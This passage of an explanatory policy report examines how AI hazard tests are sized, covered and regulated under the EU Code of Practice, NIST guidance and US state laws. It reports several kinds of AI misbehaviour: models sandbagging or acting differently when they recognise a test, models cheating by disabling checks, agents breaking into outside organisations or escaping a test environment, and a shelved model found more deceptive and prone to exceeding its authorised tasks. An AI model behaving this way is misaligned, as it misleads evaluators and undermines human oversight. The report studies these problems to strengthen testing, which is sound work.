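The team might also receive a weaker version of the model without anyone intending it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the EU, warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or levels of compression. It advises testers to compare a few results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large differences. It also notes that outside evaluators often have little money, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice.

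Elicitation can also reduce the sample size. NAAIMES recommends that testers refine their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the test items and use the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 100 items, that might leave 25. Even if the model fails all 25, its true success rate on such items could be as high as 11%.

The division prevents testers from tuning the setup to particular questions and getting a score that is too high. In a hazard test, that error is cautious because it overstates the danger. A regulator with few test items might accept a somewhat inflated score in exchange for a larger final sample, though the developer would have good reason to object.

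### Coverage of code and coverage of tasks

Software engineers have long argued about whether requiring a minimum level of code coverage improves tests. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. They planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each set caught. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested parts of a program but a poor target.

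*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), by Yiqun Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, later disputed the comparison, arguing that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed in this way. Programmers normally raise coverage by adding tests, so fixing the number removes part of what a coverage target achieves. The dispute is about how much high coverage proves, but low coverage is still a warning because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs.

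High code coverage can mislead because a test may run a line of code without properly checking the result. AI tests also depend on their checkers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work in every trial but, according to an external check, solved only 44% of the tasks. A checker that accepts bad work overstates a model's ability. In a hazard test, it is more dangerous for a checker to reject working answers, for example because they are in an unexpected format, since this understates what the model can do.

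Coverage is also harder to define for dangerous tasks than for code. A program has a countable number of lines, but nobody has a complete list of the harmful things an AI model might do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term "content validity" for whether a test covers all relevant aspects of what it is meant to measure. A regulator would have to decide which aspects those are. Three possibilities are:

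- Topics: the share of listed dangerous abilities that the test addresses.
- Steps: the share of the stages on a route to harm, from planning to execution, that it includes.
- Conditions: the range of task lengths, languages, tools and ways of asking.

A test with many questions can still leave whole topics uncovered. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from existing benchmarks by the abilities they tested and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or carrying out AI research. Adding more questions of the same kinds would not have filled these gaps. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) covers more test conditions by repeating benchmark items in altered forms and in more realistic scenarios where the model acts as an agent.

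Coverage of steps matters because failing one step can keep a model from attempting the later ones. In OpenAI's simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Those zeros don't show which later stages a model could complete if a person helped it past the first. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Counting the completed steps shows partial progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss.

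Developers could meet any of these coverage minimums with weak questions. A test with one badly written task for each listed ability covers the whole list but may detect nothing. A better check might use positive controls, like the planted faults in the Java study. Evaluators could assemble models with known abilities in different parts of the list and count how many of those abilities the test finds. A test that covers ten areas but detects a known ability in only four of them would then get credit for four. Planted abilities may be easier to find than real ones, so even this count could be too high.

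### Models that respond to being tested

Unlike a generic tablet or a water pipe, an AI model can behave differently when someone tests it. NAAIMES warns that this may happen when a prompt contains signs of a test. Testers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Rate estimates and capability tests are both weaker when a model can recognise that it is being tested. If the model adopts a single cautious strategy whenever it recognises a test, thousands of clean answers are mostly repeated evidence of that strategy. Kaur argues that the evaluator then learns little more about how the model will behave in use by adding prompts. A positive control can also mislead if the reference model shows its ability while the model under test holds back.

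Researchers study deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", by building models that hide known abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes further training as a strong way to recover hidden abilities, even with only a few correct examples. This is a reason to let independent testers retrain a model instead of only prompting it. Models built to sandbag are also more demanding positive controls than cooperative models, and the ability they hide can be harmless, such as answering general-knowledge questions. But researchers made these models underperform, and a model that learned to do so in some other way might respond differently.

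If nobody can rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), a developer can rely less on capability scores. In the worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), sandbagging would add an unmeasurable error to every statement about what the system can do. The case therefore relies on safeguards that don't depend on those statements, such as checking the code the AI agent produces.

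Models can also score too high by finding the answers online, disabling a check or taking other shortcuts. NAAIMES recommends restricting internet access and scanning run records for cheating. In a hazard test, cheating gives the developer a legitimate reason to discard successes, much as Michigan's regulator had stated reasons for discarding two high lead readings in Flint. But some shortcuts are evidence of a dangerous ability, particularly in a test of hacking. A developer that checks every success for cheating but never checks the failures for refusals, software faults or a badly configured model will get too low a score. The rule should require the same scrutiny of successes and failures, and the developer should report the score with and without the runs it excluded.

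## What current AI rules require: the EU Code of Practice and US measurement guidance

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them and to limit "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm linked to a model's advanced capabilities. The Act states this duty in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail in a chapter on safety and security. Developers who follow it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

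Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only, but not Meta. Even for signatories, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The chapter contains both design rules and result rules, but its numbers mostly concern time and paperwork.

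| Subject | What the developer must do | Number in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size and power | Show that results are accurate, for example through "large enough sample sizes" | None |
| Elicitation | Use at least state-of-the-art methods | None |
| Time for the testing team | Allow enough to design, run and analyse each test | 20 business days suits most tests |
| Sample outputs for the regulator | Include random examples from each relevant test | At least five |
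| Acceptance criteria | Write its own, and add a safety margin | None |
| Report on its most capable models | Keep it up to date | Every six months, with exceptions |

### Testing standards without sample sizes

Under the Code, a developer's tests must have "internal validity", meaning that the results are accurate for the setting in which the testers obtained them. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives 11 examples of how to show this. They include using a large enough sample, measuring statistical significance and power, keeping test questions out of the training data, and rerunning tests under different conditions. No single example is compulsory. A developer that calculates its test's power and gets 30% has still measured it, although the regulator could argue that such a test lacks rigour.

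The rule on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, is firmer. Developers must minimise the risk of underestimating a model's abilities, including when the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios and the tools ordinary users are likely to have. This minimum standard for test design rises as methods improve, but developers write the scenarios, so they can lower the required effort by assuming a weak attacker.

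The Code precisely defines an attacker in its rules on protecting models from theft, where an outside group means roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar definition for elicitation would give the regulator something to check. It would also be realistic, since OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with a similar budget when they retrained gpt-oss.

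The Code deals with selective reporting better than with sample size. Before release, a developer must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also explain how it elicited and scored the model's performance. That duty should reveal many hidden reruns, unless the developer decides the inconvenient ones are irrelevant. The five random outputs are a weaker check. If a software fault spoils 20% of a model's attempts, five random examples will miss it about a third of the time, though the AI Office can request more.

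### Acceptance criteria that developers write themselves

Measure 4.1 requires a result cutoff, but each developer chooses where to set it. For the four main risks, the developer must define measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is adequate. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it fixes the problem.

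The requirement for an unreached tier does little if no model can reach that tier, as with Anthropic's upper threshold in its 2025 trial of biological weapons plans. The Code also says that tiers must be "appropriate", which gives the AI Office grounds to object to such a tier if it notices the problem.

Developers can also change their criteria, but they must record each change and the reason for it in a changelog, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the change. The Code does not explicitly ban changing a criterion after seeing a result. A regulator could spot such a change by comparing the dates of the changes with the dates of the tests, much as an inspector in Flint could have compared the two lists of addresses.

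The most useful part of Measure 4.1 is its safety margin, which must account for uncertainty in the tests, including weak elicitation. Suppose a developer would consider a model dangerous if it completed 20% of a set of tasks, and the model completes six out of 50, or 12%. That is below the cutoff, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 24%. If the model completed 24 out of 200 tasks, the rate would still be 12%, but the interval would extend only to about 17%. If better prompts and tools would raise the success rate by half, however, the model would complete 36 out of 200, and the interval would again extend to about 24%. The result of 24 out of 200 would therefore pass if the safety margin covered only sampling error, but not if it also covered weak elicitation.

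The Code therefore accounts for a kind of error that confidence intervals leave out. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so one developer could subtract two percentage points and another could halve its threshold.

### Models that count as "similarly safe"

Appendix 2.2 lets a developer skip some of these steps if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have reached the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the clause as one of several that focus the Code on the most advanced models. The clause makes sense for a cheaper or smaller version of a model the developer has already assessed.

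A new model qualifies for a particular risk under three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks, covering both general and risk-specific abilities, are all no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no differences likely to increase the risk materially.

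A model with this status doesn't need independent external evaluators before release, and the Code gives outside researchers no right to free access afterwards. The developer needn't publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates also stop. A benchmark comparison can therefore remove several checks that might have revealed a mistake in it.

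Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions and both models answer about half of them correctly. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points. A new model could therefore score nine points higher than the reference model without the increase being statistically significant.

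If a developer treated every increase within that margin as negligible, it would be using a significance rule with the same weakness as the early test for generic drugs. The table compares that rule with an interval cutoff, which requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase to be below five points. The five-point limit is only an illustration, because the Code doesn't give one.

| Questions | 95% margin on the difference | "No significant increase": model 5 points better passes | Interval cutoff: model 5 points better passes | Interval cutoff: equally capable model passes |
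|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 points | 83% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 39% | 2.5% | 61% |
| 2,100 | 3.0 points | 10% | 2.5% | 90% |

With 200 questions, even a model ten points better would pass the significance rule about half the time. Taking the Code literally and allowing no measured increase would be safer, but an equally capable model would then fail nearly half the time by chance.

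These figures can overstate the noise, because both models normally answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the margin for 200 questions falls from 9.8 to 6.9 points, and the same precision takes about half as many questions. A regulator could require developers to compare the models question by question, which needs no extra testing.

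Requiring the benchmark condition to hold on "all" relevant benchmarks also helps. A model that is five points better on each of five independent 200-question benchmarks has only a 39% chance of showing no significant increase on any of them. But real benchmarks overlap, and the developer decides which ones are relevant. It could choose benchmarks on which the reference model already scores close to 100%, leaving the new model little room to show improvement.

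However, Appendix 2.2 also requires developers comparing scores to allow for measurement error "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". Together, this requirement and the word "negligible" rule out the significance rule. "Negligible" describes the margin of error, and ten points on a 200-question test is hardly negligible. The safety margin must also count against the developer, because a margin that grew with the noise and worked in the developer's favour would provide no safety. The sensible reading is therefore an interval cutoff, under which the new model's score could exceed the reference model's by only a small amount even after the developer adds the uncertainty.

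That reading still requires two numbers, the largest tolerable increase and the level of confidence, and the Code specifies neither. It does allow developers to disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. A developer could use this to defend a five-point allowance on a general knowledge test, but the same allowance would be harder to defend on a test of building biological weapons.

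Small increases could also add up if each new model served as the reference for the next, so that five increases of four points would total 20. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a similarly safe model has skipped parts of it. The text doesn't prohibit such chains outright, however, so it would help if the AI Office confirmed this reading. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

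### Who can challenge a developer's tests

Only the AI Office can force a developer to change its tests or criteria. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the EU market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first power is the most relevant here because the AI Office could run a larger test instead of arguing with a developer about whether its sample was large enough.

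Outsiders can also give the regulator evidence. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that any person or organisation can complain about a suspected violation. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel, as do whistleblowers. But outsiders will rarely have the details they need to criticise a test, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary with sensitive material removed. Independent evaluators with access to a released model are better placed, because a developer normally can't delay the publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

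Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with its powers. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. When the Code came out, the experts who led its drafting called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They also noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by paying well above normal government salaries.

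The AI Office began enforcement by asking developers for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

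It isn't clear whether the law covers those incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Code itself covers development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. Those cases would concern agents that caused harm outside the laboratory. A dispute about whether a developer's clean test result came from too small a sample would be a different and probably harder case.

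### What NIST advises on uncertainty

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes measurement guidance and doesn't approve AI models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models, meant to make results more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drew on research into how reliably AI agents perform.

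A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. It distinguishes two quantities that people often report as a single accuracy score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test samples. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations.

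The margin of error can differ greatly between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Suppose a model always answers the same 100 of 200 questions correctly and gets the other 100 wrong. It scores exactly 50% every time, so there is no uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy. Its generalised accuracy still has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points, because the model might have done better or worse on a different 200 questions. A developer relying on Appendix 2.2 could run the same questions 100 times and truthfully report a negligible margin of error for benchmark accuracy. A regulator concerned with what the model can do should require the margin for generalised accuracy.

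AI 800-3 recommends a method called a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties together and treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. NIST tested the method on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method can also show how much of the variation comes from the questions. Like any statistical model, it can mislead if its assumptions are wrong.

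As with generic drugs, an interval cutoff would encourage developers to use the more precise method, while a "no significant increase" rule would encourage them to use the cruder one.

A developer can use NIST's documents to calculate a margin of error, but they don't establish how large a margin is acceptable for releasing a dangerous model. The international guidance from NAAIMES also excludes the interpretation of results. A regulator could require developers to follow either set of guidance as part of a design minimum, but would still have to set the cutoff.

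### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk and how they assess their models against them. Before releasing a new model, they must summarise those assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum sample size, statistical power or elicitation effort, and no maximum level of capability.

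SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that publishes a precise cutoff and then ignores it therefore breaks the law. Publishing a vague cutoff carries much less legal risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", an outcome rule with no numerical threshold. It would also have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

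Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

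Most of these ideas concern who tests a model and when. Only the waiting period specifies a number, and it would guarantee time for testing but not that the time was used well. The power to block training would be a result rule, but it would need a threshold or a standard of proof to be predictable. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Detailed testing requirements do tend to favour companies that already have large testing teams.

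### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes stop a release under their own rules. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

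These accounts describe the kind of failure but don't give a score, a cutoff or a number of trials, so an outsider can't tell by how much the model missed the standard or whether the rule allowed for uncertainty. The decision does show that a company's own result standard can delay a valuable product. It also shows that the tests were sensitive enough to find a problem, since the standard would have had no effect otherwise.

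OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, since its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face two months earlier. So the case is weak evidence of how a company would handle a borderline result that outsiders didn't know about.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Either a better model or a change in the tests or the standard could explain why this release went ahead and the earlier one did not, though a better model is the more obvious explanation. Publishing both models' scores on the same tests would show which explanation is right.

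A regulator might also want to see failed results, as the FDA does for generic drugs. Under the EU Code, a developer owes the AI Office a report by the time it places a model on the market, so a model that never reaches the market may not need one. The Code doesn't specify whether the report on a retrained successor must include its predecessor's failed tests. This gap matters more for AI models than for products that companies rarely change, because developers will often release a revised model after a failure.

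### The case for numbers and the case for flexibility

Earlier drafting of the EU Code considered key performance indicators (KPIs), which would have given the commitments measurable targets. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out, strengthened the reporting duties instead, and stated that KPIs were not expected in the final version. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, had called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures".

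Regulating outcomes works only if someone other than the developer defines the outcome and the test can detect a bad outcome. Under the final Code, developers choose both the acceptance criteria and the sample size. Loosening the design rules further would leave the AI Office with very little to enforce.

The main argument for putting numbers in law is that officials can check whether companies have met them. A staff of thirty-six can quickly check whether a test had 2,000 independent questions, but deciding whether 200 were "large enough" takes expert judgement and is open to dispute. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would probably argue that the phrase was too vague for it to know it was breaking the rule. Numerical requirements also protect careful developers from less careful competitors. At present, a company that pays for a larger test is more likely than a less careful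 rival to find a reason not to release its model.

The best argument for flexibility is that no single number suits every test. The right size for an uplift trial depends on the effect it must detect, developers can inflate a prompt count with paraphrases, and fixed computing budgets soon become outdated. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, but developers may release several generations of models in that time.

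The drafters assumed that only about five to 15 developers would have to follow the safety chapter, few enough for the AI Office to discuss each one's tests in detail. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years. Case-by-case judgement would then become much harder, and the similarly safe rule would probably get far more use.

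Legislators could instead specify the calculation in law and let the regulator set the numbers. As Vaccaro and colleagues propose for uplift trials, a developer would have to name the smallest effect of concern before testing and show that its test had enough power to detect it. The developer would also report the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. The regulator would publish default values for each type of test and revise them as models changed. The FDA regulates generic drugs in a similar way, with a general standard in law and the 80% to 125% range in guidance.

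The EU could do this without rewriting the Code, because developers must already interpret the Code in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Appendix 2.2 would be a good place to start, because it needs only a maximum increase, a confidence level and an instruction to use generalised accuracy.
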